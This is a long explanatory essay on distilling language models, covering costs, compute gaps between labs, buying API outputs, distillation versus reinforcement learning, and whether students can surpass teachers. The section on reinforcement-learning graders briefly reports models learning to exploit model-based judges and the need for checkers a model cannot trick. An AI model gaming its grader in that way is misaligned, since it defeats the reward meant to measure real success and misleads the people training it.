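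In theory, a follower should be able to skip many experiments because the leader has already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of distilling Claude on a large scale. But much of MiniMax's training budget went into a video model, and without it the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and it doesn't show that distillation has freed followers from most of the cost of experiments.

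### Building on someone else's base model

The largest cost in the worked example, the $5 million for pretraining, is the easiest to avoid. Several small teams have made capable models for very little money by starting from Alibaba's open-weight models.

In January 2025, NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1. According to the *Sky-T1* announcement, the team collected 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview and had GPT-4o-mini tidy them up. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 19 hours using eight H100s, at a cost of about $450.

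In the same month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student could learn from far fewer examples. The team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. Fine-tuning alone brought the student to 50.0% on AIME 2024. Adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning, to keep it from finishing too early, raised its score to 56.7%. The teacher scored 60.0%.

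Neither price covers the whole project. NovaSky's $450 leaves out the cost of generating the data. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,000 traces, then used two Qwen models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help pick the best 1,000. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better, but choosing 1,000 by simpler methods, such as at random, lowered AIME scores by about 30%.

The SERA project, published in January 2026, applied the same approach to coding agents, which are closer to what developers now want. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on output from open-weight GLM models and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. The table compares these projects with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

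| Student | Teacher | Examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | $450 (training only) | AIME 2024: from 16.7% to 43.3% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | tens of dollars (training only) | AIME 2024: from 26.7% to 56.7% |
| R1 student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | about $13,000 (data and estimated training) | AIME 2024: 72.6% |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 16,000 | $1,500 to $3,000 (data and training) | SWE-bench Verified: from 24.4% to 46.6% |

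Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same Qwen model. Their starting scores differ by only three problems on a 30-problem competition, because the two teams tested the model differently.

SERA costs more when the distiller runs the teacher on rented chips than when it buys the teacher's outputs through an API. With rented chips, spending the first $75 raised the student's score by 9 points, and spending forty times as much raised it by another 13. With a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, the student reached 49.5%, while GLM-4.6 scored 60.8%.

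The second part of the popular claim is therefore false for a small team that wants a good model for one kind of task. A few thousand dollars is enough if somebody else has released a suitable base model.

### What a download doesn't provide

Distillers still need expertise. SERA's team was small, with one researcher, two engineers and two advisers sharing 32 GPUs, but it tested 78 experimental conditions three times each. NovaSky found that adding programming examples to its mathematics data lowered the student's AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%. It had to add harder problems in both subjects to recover the loss. A team that couldn't diagnose a drop like this would train a weaker student from the same base model and teacher.

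Training agents usually requires test environments too, which are isolated computer systems where a model can edit and run software and automatic tests check the result. Building thousands of them is laborious. They are especially important for reinforcement learning, which also needs a lot of computing power.

Shen and colleagues found a way to avoid the tests. They asked the teacher to make a change somewhere in a program, describe it, and then attempt the same change from the description alone. They then compared the two versions line by line as a rough check of quality. Students trained on unchecked examples did just as well, at least up to about 7,400 examples. The team suspects that its students were mostly learning to navigate a codebase and turn an instruction into an edit. If so, correct code may matter more once a student has mastered those skills, and the test environments would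 become necessary again.

A developer that builds on a downloaded model also starts no higher than the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months. In every project in the table, the student scored below its teacher on the benchmark shown. To go further, a developer has to pretrain a better base model or put much more work into refining an existing one.

The best open-weight models are also far bigger than the students in these projects, and the main difficulty in fine-tuning them is memory. Fine-tuning a model like R1 takes little more arithmetic than fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time, but all 671 billion have to be in memory. At two bytes each, they fill 1.3 terabytes, more than 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold, and training takes several times more memory than that. Running such a model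 for millions of users takes many more chips, however its developer trained it.

### Can distillation make up for a tenfold shortage?

Companies that want to compete with the leaders face a much larger bill. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay, from April, asks whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can use it efficiently enough to keep up. It considers three ways of doing so:

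- inventing better algorithms and improving data faster than richer rivals;
- copying the rivals' innovations;
- using the rivals' models, mainly by training on their outputs.

To close the compute gap, each method has to help the poorer lab much more than the richer one. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories can out-invent the leaders. A shortage of chips may push the poorer laboratories to take risks on more efficient designs, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Copying works better than inventing, as when several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But the leaders can learn from the poorer laboratories too, particularly when those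 laboratories publish their models, and a follower that learns of a new idea may need three months for a training run while the leader continues to improve.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, based on three pieces of evidence. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students reached scores on GPQA that would otherwise have taken several times more pretraining compute, and scores on MATH that would have taken orders of magnitude more. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%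 of the time.

These comparisons are rough, as the essay acknowledges. One compares pretraining compute, another the number of tokens and the third the number of parameters, and these can't be converted exactly into one another. OpenAI also had full access to its own teachers, so an outside distiller may not be able to match what it achieved with its mini models. But the R1 evidence is more relevant than Epoch AI supposed. R1's students learned only from its text, not from its token probabilities as a footnote says, so a customer of a closed model could use the same method.

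The essay gives several reasons for doubting that distillation covers a tenfold shortage:

- small students lose some of the teacher's abilities;
- distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use;
- the leaders can keep their best models to themselves;
- a follower still has to do reinforcement learning of its own.

Its author tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut the compute needed fivefold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had half.

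Even that may be too generous, because leaders distil as well. Lambert notes in Interconnects that frontier laboratories use unreleased models to generate training data. Only the part of the saving that the leader doesn't share can narrow the gap. The gap can also grow. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If a leader's computing power triples while its rival's stays the same, a rival that had a tenth of the leader's computing power now has a thirtieth. If distillation then cuts the rival's needs fivefold, it still has only a sixth of what it needs.

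So the second part of the claim is true for companies trying to match the frontier in every area. Distillation may save them much of the cost, but the rest is still far more than a small team can afford.

### Buying outputs instead of chips

These calculations treat a company's own chips as its only source of compute. Lambert argues in Interconnects that buying a model's outputs is a way to get more compute, because the provider's chips generate them. This matters most to a laboratory that has money but can't buy enough chips, as is the case for many Chinese developers under American export controls. Getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. Even without export controls, a customer can pay for outputs as it goes, while a large cluster is a large financial commitment. Olmo 3's developers relied on a government supercomputer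 and donated cloud credits to generate data, because they had neither the chips nor the money to do it alone.

The answers can also be reused. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model.

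Chinese companies may have obtained far more than that. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot had conducted over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude and MiniMax over 13 million. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks this could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens and a tenfold increase would be very reasonable. The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens were used in training.

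At $15 per million, the tokens in Lambert's range would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. MiniMax alone spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, Denain and Wu report. Training on the tokens would also take relatively little compute, since one pass over 400 billion tokens takes 1/45 as much as pretraining the same model on 18 trillion.

For some distillers, the shortage of data may matter more than the shortage of chips. The blog Interconnected reports, after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, that China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training data. Laboratories inside large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from the parent company's other businesses. Independent ones like DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax can't, so they have more reason to distil. More chips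 would help them generate data with their own models, but that data wouldn't contain examples of skills the models lacked.

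## Can a teacher's outputs replace reinforcement learning?

A lab whose model lacks a skill can buy examples generated by a stronger model, or train its own model with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the work behind frontier models. If a teacher's outputs can replace it, distillation saves labs behind the frontier more work every year, but if they only help a model get started, distillation saves a shrinking share of the work.

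### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning works most reliably on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, is typical. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this cycle:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
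3. Each attempt receives an advantage, equal to (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new attempts.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes have the strongest effect.

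Reinforcement learning has to use the model's own attempts because it adjusts the probabilities of what the model actually does. Another model's solution shows one good route, but it doesn't show which of the student's habits lead to mistakes, or how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the total loss from small imitation errors grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long could have a hundred times the loss.

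Writing the attempts usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 5.3 million attempts (10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each). Writing is slow because a model has to produce one token after another, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. Chips may also sit idle while the longest attempts finish. *Seer* (2025) found that writing took 63% to 87% of each cycle in three production workloads. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%, but found only 49% to 58% in its own smaller tests.

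*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the full compute used for two models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed runs took another 775. Further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences took 327 GPU-hours combined. A distiller who could skip reinforcement learning would have saved most of the compute used to refine these models.

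### A first foothold

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it averages one success in ten tries, the chance is 81%. Training on a teacher's solutions can therefore be very useful even if it leaves the student unreliable, because reinforcement learning can then make the student more reliable.

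Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. They let each model try every training problem up to 256 times, then picked 10 problems that it rarely solved and 10 just beyond its reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran the whole procedure three times. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain, because the procedure also selected training problems of suitable difficulty.

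Fine-tuning on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning gave DeepSeek's model a large early gain, but little of that advantage may have remained at the end. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces raised the score to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but without the traces, reached 77.9%. The two runs used somewhat different rewards, so the gap between 74.0% and 77.9% doesn't prove that the traces did harm.

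The traces didn't require an outside teacher either. DeepSeek took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had human annotators and another of its own models rewrite them in a more readable style.

### One base model, two kinds of training

DeepSeek also compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It trained one version only on R1's outputs and the other without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table also includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which is the same size. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

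| Benchmark | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2% | 40.2% | 41.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by nearly 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may not match distilled ones even then. But it said that surpassing human abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

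The distilled model also benefited from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had used it to train R1, its much larger teacher. The experiment shows that it can be better to train a large model with reinforcement learning and distill it into a small one than to train the small one directly. This is a large saving for a follower who can query someone else's large model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a skill that no available teacher has.

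R1-Zero shows what such a developer can do. DeepSeek gave the base model problems, checkable rewards and a simple instruction to reason before answering. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1. But R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1% to 78.8%).

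Other models may have influenced R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to the base model's pretraining, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI models. As a check, it ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1, the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Copied o1 traces are therefore unlikely to explain the effect, although Qwen2-Math-7B could still have learned from older models' answers. The result also shows that a small model specialised in mathematics can learn without a teacher, but DeepSeek's earlier attempts with small models had failed.

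### New abilities or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning may have improved R1-Zero by teaching it new ways to solve problems, or by making it use abilities it had picked up in pretraining more consistently. If the second explanation is right, a teacher would be more valuable, because it could provide abilities that practice alone can't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of how many problems it can solve at all.

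Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts per problem (k) increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To check whether the base models had just guessed well, the team examined 25 school mathematics problems that one base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found that it had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

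By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 stayed above its base model at every k, so it could solve problems that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely. Combined with R1's history, this suggests that the students may have learned reasoning that DeepSeek's much larger base model could already produce occasionally.

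The study doesn't settle what reinforcement learning can do at frontier scale, because its largest models had 32 billion parameters and the team left open whether far more training would eventually make a model surpass its base model. Cai and colleagues cite later work on both sides. Some studies also find that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model learned earlier. Others find that long, carefully controlled training extends what a model can do, or that the improvement shows up when the evaluation covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

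Greater reliability can also matter as much as a new ability. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right and succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it finishes 8% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 61%. If a laboratory copies a teacher's range of skills without the practice that makes them reliable, its model might do well on short problems and still be a poor agent.

### The student writes, the teacher scores

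On-policy distillation combines features of both methods. The student writes the attempt, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher scores every token. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues define the score as

score = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the student gave Sydney a probability of 40% and the teacher gave it 8%. If the student writes "Sydney", the score is ln(0.08/0.40), or −1.61, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "Canberra", to which the teacher gave 90% and the student 50%, the score is +0.59. The average score over everything the student might write is −0.51, and it rises to zero only when the two distributions match.

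This feedback is much more detailed than a single reward for an attempt thousands of tokens long, so the student learns faster. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation of its small Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

Customers of a closed model normally can't use this method, because the model's replies won't include probabilities like the 8% for Sydney. Even with that number, a negative score doesn't tell the student what to write instead. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two finer versions, one that compares the most probable tokens at each position and one that compares the whole vocabulary. These provide more information, but they take more computation and can make training unstable.

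### Merging a company's own specialists

Developers can use their own models as teachers in this way because they have full access to them. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose training merges several teachers by on-policy distillation. Developers merge teachers because reinforcement learning in one field can weaken a model's skills in another.

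Ma and colleagues copy one fine-tuned model several times and turn each copy into a specialist through reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering. The original model then attempts problems from all the fields, and the matching specialist scores the original model's tokens. The next table compares this method with other ways of combining the same skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the original model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three fields.

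| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 48.5% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 78% |
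| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

The last two rows matter most for output distillation, because fine-tuning on text is the method available to customers of a closed model. Fine-tuning worked as well as on-policy distillation, which uses token-by-token scoring, on instructions and about as well on mathematics. On software engineering, which requires many steps, it closed only 65% of the gap, compared with 95% for on-policy distillation. Followers who can only see a teacher's text may therefore be most disadvantaged on the long tasks that developers now care about most.

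Token probabilities from a stronger outside model wouldn't necessarily fix this. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6%, below where it had started. With a version of the method that compared the 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. The larger model's way of writing was too different from the student's, so it mostly penalised what the student wrote. This mismatch isn't inevitable, since Alibaba successfully used large models in its Qwen3 family to teach small ones.

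The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The merged model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. But *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a small model acquired its specialists' skills unevenly, even when every problem went to the right specialist.

This use of distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because the specialists first need reinforcement learning to acquire their skills. It also doesn't make a company dependent on a rival. Technical reports from 2026 often use "distillation" to mean this internal merging, so the word alone isn't evidence of copying.

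### Does distillation matter more or less now?

In June 2026, Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued that people overstate how much Chinese laboratories depend on American models. He believes that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large improvements come from the reinforcement learning itself. The preparation is also optional, since R1-Zero was trained without it. A developer can instead have its own model answer each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct answers, although this uses more compute. The main difficulties are building varied test environments and checkers that a model can't trick, and Beren thinks laboratories have to develop those abilities themselves.

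Ben Thompson reached the opposite conclusion in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* in July. He argued that distillation had become a bigger advantage over the past year because reinforcement learning had become more important. He wrote that Chinese laboratories can improve quickly and cheaply by using frontier models as teachers instead of building training environments from scratch.

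In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert replied that Chinese laboratories aren't using the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He considers models unreliable graders and the best ones too expensive for the job. He thinks distillation helps mainly in fine-tuning, especially when a laboratory enters a new field such as research-level physics. A long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and as that process grows, the teacher contributes less to the final result. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a laboratory behind the frontier may do just as well with an open-weight one.

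Lambert's point about cost is weaker than it sounds. At the prices Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, a closed model could have graded all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts for about $430,000, assuming it read 10,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, though today's agents produce much longer attempts, which would cost more to grade. A better objection is that graders are unreliable. DeepSeek avoided using models to judge reasoning in R1-Zero's training because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using Claude for this kind of grading, but Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to have a substantial effect.

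Thompson could still be right, because a strong model can help write the problems, tests and simulated software projects that a student trains on. Beren and Lambert both say that good tasks and environments are scarce, and neither rules out this kind of help. The student would then learn entirely from its own attempts but owe much of its progress to the teacher. Thompson offers no evidence that this happens on a large scale. Beren and Lambert have the stronger case on reasoning traces, since R1-Zero shows that a capable base model can do without them on problems with checkable answers. They have less evidence for long agent tasks, where a first success is harder to get.

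A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A laboratory would take one large base model and give several copies the same amount of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Before that, one copy would train on a closed model's traces, another on an open-weight model's, and a third on its own correct answers. If the copies ended up performing equally well, the closed teacher would only have saved time at the start. If its student stayed ahead no matter how long training continued, Beren and Lambert would be underestimating distillation. To test Thompson's claim, the laboratory would also have to vary who wrote the tasks and who graded the attempts.

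American providers' records could show how distillers use teacher models. Requests for complete solutions would suggest they are collecting data for fine-tuning. Requests to score another model's attempts, or to write tasks with automatic tests, would mean the teacher is contributing to reinforcement learning.

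## Can a student surpass its teacher?

Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher because the rewards depend on whether an attempt succeeds, not on what the teacher would have written. It is harder to see how copying could do the same. The usual argument that it can't is logically valid, but distillers can often avoid the conditions it assumes.

### The ceiling argument

If a student is trained only to minimise its distance from the teacher's distribution, the best it can do is match that distribution exactly, which brings the distance to zero. It would then have the same expected score as the teacher on any test.

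In the earlier example, the teacher gave Canberra a 90% probability of being the capital of Australia. A student that gave it 99%, and shrank the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne in proportion, would be more accurate. But its divergence from the teacher would be 0.14 instead of zero, so further training would lower that probability back to 90%.

Adding teachers doesn't help by itself. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model trained on a random mixture of several teachers' answers learns the average of their probabilities. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. If three teachers get 50%, 60% and 70% of questions right, the student gets 60%, even with unlimited data and the capacity to learn any pattern.

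The argument assumes that:

- the student picks its words with exactly the probabilities it has learned;
- it trains on whatever the teacher writes, right or wrong;
- it has one teacher, or several whose answers it receives in a random mixture;
- its only goal is to match the teacher;
- it ends up matching the teacher perfectly.

If any one of these fails, the student may be able to get ahead.

### Averaging out errors

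Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, and each answer is independent of the last. Someone asks it the same question 25 times and takes the more common answer. The chance that this majority is right is

P = sum over k from 13 to 25 of C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

where C(25, k) is the number of ways in which exactly k of the 25 answers can be right. With 5 answers the chance is 68%, and with 101 it is 98%. A distiller can train a student on the majority answers, so that it learns to give in one attempt what the teacher gives in 25.

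A student can get the same benefit without an explicit vote. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it always picks the most probable token. If 60% of the answers a student saw to some kind of question were right, it will answer correctly 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setup, with experts mixed at random, a model can beat the best expert only at a low temperature.

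"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested this idea on chess, training 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games between players below a maximum rating. The models saw the moves and the result of each game, but not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always play the move it rates most probable, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would normally score about 95% of the available points. The gain came mostly from a few positions where weak players often blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would choose tends to be sound.

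The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Its training games were less varied, which Zhang and colleagues suspect was the reason. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. The researchers also stress that averaging removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

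Voting fails when the errors are correlated. Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, it averages 60%. But the majority vote of 25 answers is right on almost all the easy questions and only 2% of the hard ones, so the overall score falls to 51%. A language model that gets a question wrong will often repeat the same mistake, and training on its majority answers would then make the student more consistently wrong.

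A student that outperforms its teacher's ordinary answers only by averaging them might still do worse than the teacher does at a low temperature or with a majority vote. The student's lasting advantage is that it needs only one attempt, while the teacher needs 25 for a majority vote.

### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

A distiller can test the answers instead of counting votes. If a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, four independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. An automatic check can pick it out, so the student trains only on correct solutions.

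Checking the teacher's answers adds information the teacher lacks, since it may not know which of its four attempts works. But checking can't help with problems the teacher never solves, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Discarding wrong answers also doesn't guarantee a better student, as Guha and colleagues found.

Selection seems to have worked for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned mostly from synthetic data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues name GPT-4o as its teacher in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). They collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from websites and existing datasets, and found questions written by people substantially more effective than synthetic ones. For one large set of questions, they generated several answers to each. They threw out questions on which all the answers agreed, because these were too easy, and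 questions on which the answers had nothing in common. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. They checked generated code by running it.

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and the competition problems of MATH (80.4% to 74.6%). Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain this, because Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on school mathematics contests that took place after Microsoft finished collecting its data. But GPT-4o won on the other 11 benchmarks in the same comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 39.4% and Phi-4 scored 3.0%.

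The student therefore surpassed its teacher at a kind of reasoning where Microsoft could filter the answers, but stayed far behind in factual knowledge. It also didn't reach the frontier, because OpenAI had launched o1 three months earlier.

### Several teachers with different strengths

A group of teachers can know more than any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on short texts that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model trained on all their texts got over 80% of the facts right, because the false beliefs rarely coincided.

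Real non-experts often share the same misconceptions. A student can still do better than all its teachers if each of them supplies more of the answers in the subjects it knows best. For two teachers, a and b, the student's chance of being right on a question is

(r_a + r_b)/2 + (g_a − g_b) · (r_a − r_b)/2

where r is a teacher's chance of being right and g is the share of the training answers that come from it. The first part is the average that the ceiling argument predicts. The second is positive when the better teacher supplies more of the answers, and Abreu and colleagues proved that it must be positive on average for the student to beat both.

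Suppose one model gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry, while another gets 50% in law and 90% in chemistry. Both average 70%, and so does a student that copies them equally. If the student instead learns 90% of its answers in each subject from the model that is better at it, it gets 86% in both. A distiller with access to several companies' models can test them first to find out which is better at each subject. This method produces a student with a higher average than either teacher, but the student doesn't beat the better teacher in either subject.

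Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that none of the teachers can answer. One teacher may have learned who founded a company, and another where that person was born. A student that learns both facts could name the birthplace of the company's founder, if it has learned to combine facts in this way.

### Aiming past the teacher

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, normally pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, changed the target. They compared the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before distillation, and aimed further in the same direction:

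log(target) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) · (log(teacher) − log(reference))

At λ = 1, the target is the teacher's distribution. At λ = 1.25, if the reference gives a token 40% and the teacher gives it 60%, the target is about 65%, assuming there is only one alternative. Setting λ above 1 makes most sense when the teacher is a copy of the student that was further trained with reinforcement learning, because the difference between them is what that training changed.

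Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, used the teacher even less. They found that the gap between teacher and student was 3.5 times as large on stylistic words and formatting as on mathematical content, so much of ordinary on-policy distillation goes into copying style. They instead measured how far the student had already moved from its base model, and reinforced those changes wherever the teacher's probabilities pointed in the same direction.

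The table gives average scores on competition mathematics. The two groups used different sets of tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Student size | Teacher | Teacher's score | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | Same size, after reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | 30 billion | 59.7% | 42.6% | 45.3% |
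| Fang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 30 billion | 73.8% | 43.2% | 53.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 billion | 30 billion | 73.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | 8 billion | 30 billion | 73.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% |

Yang and colleagues trained a student that beat its same-size teacher by 2 points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score to only 46.9%, so the gap wasn't simply due to stopping its training too soon. They also merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist into one student that beat both. But training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, and a student with a much larger teacher remained 14 points behind it.

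The 8-billion-parameter student in the last row is the most striking result, because its teacher was larger and started far above the student's initial score of 37.0%. However, the student is one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can also write long reasoning traces in a "thinking" mode that was switched off for the tests. Part of the improvement may therefore be an ability that Alibaba had already trained into the model. The teacher was still essential. When Fang and colleagues removed it in a test with the smallest student, the answers shrank to 5 to 13 tokens and the score fell to zero.

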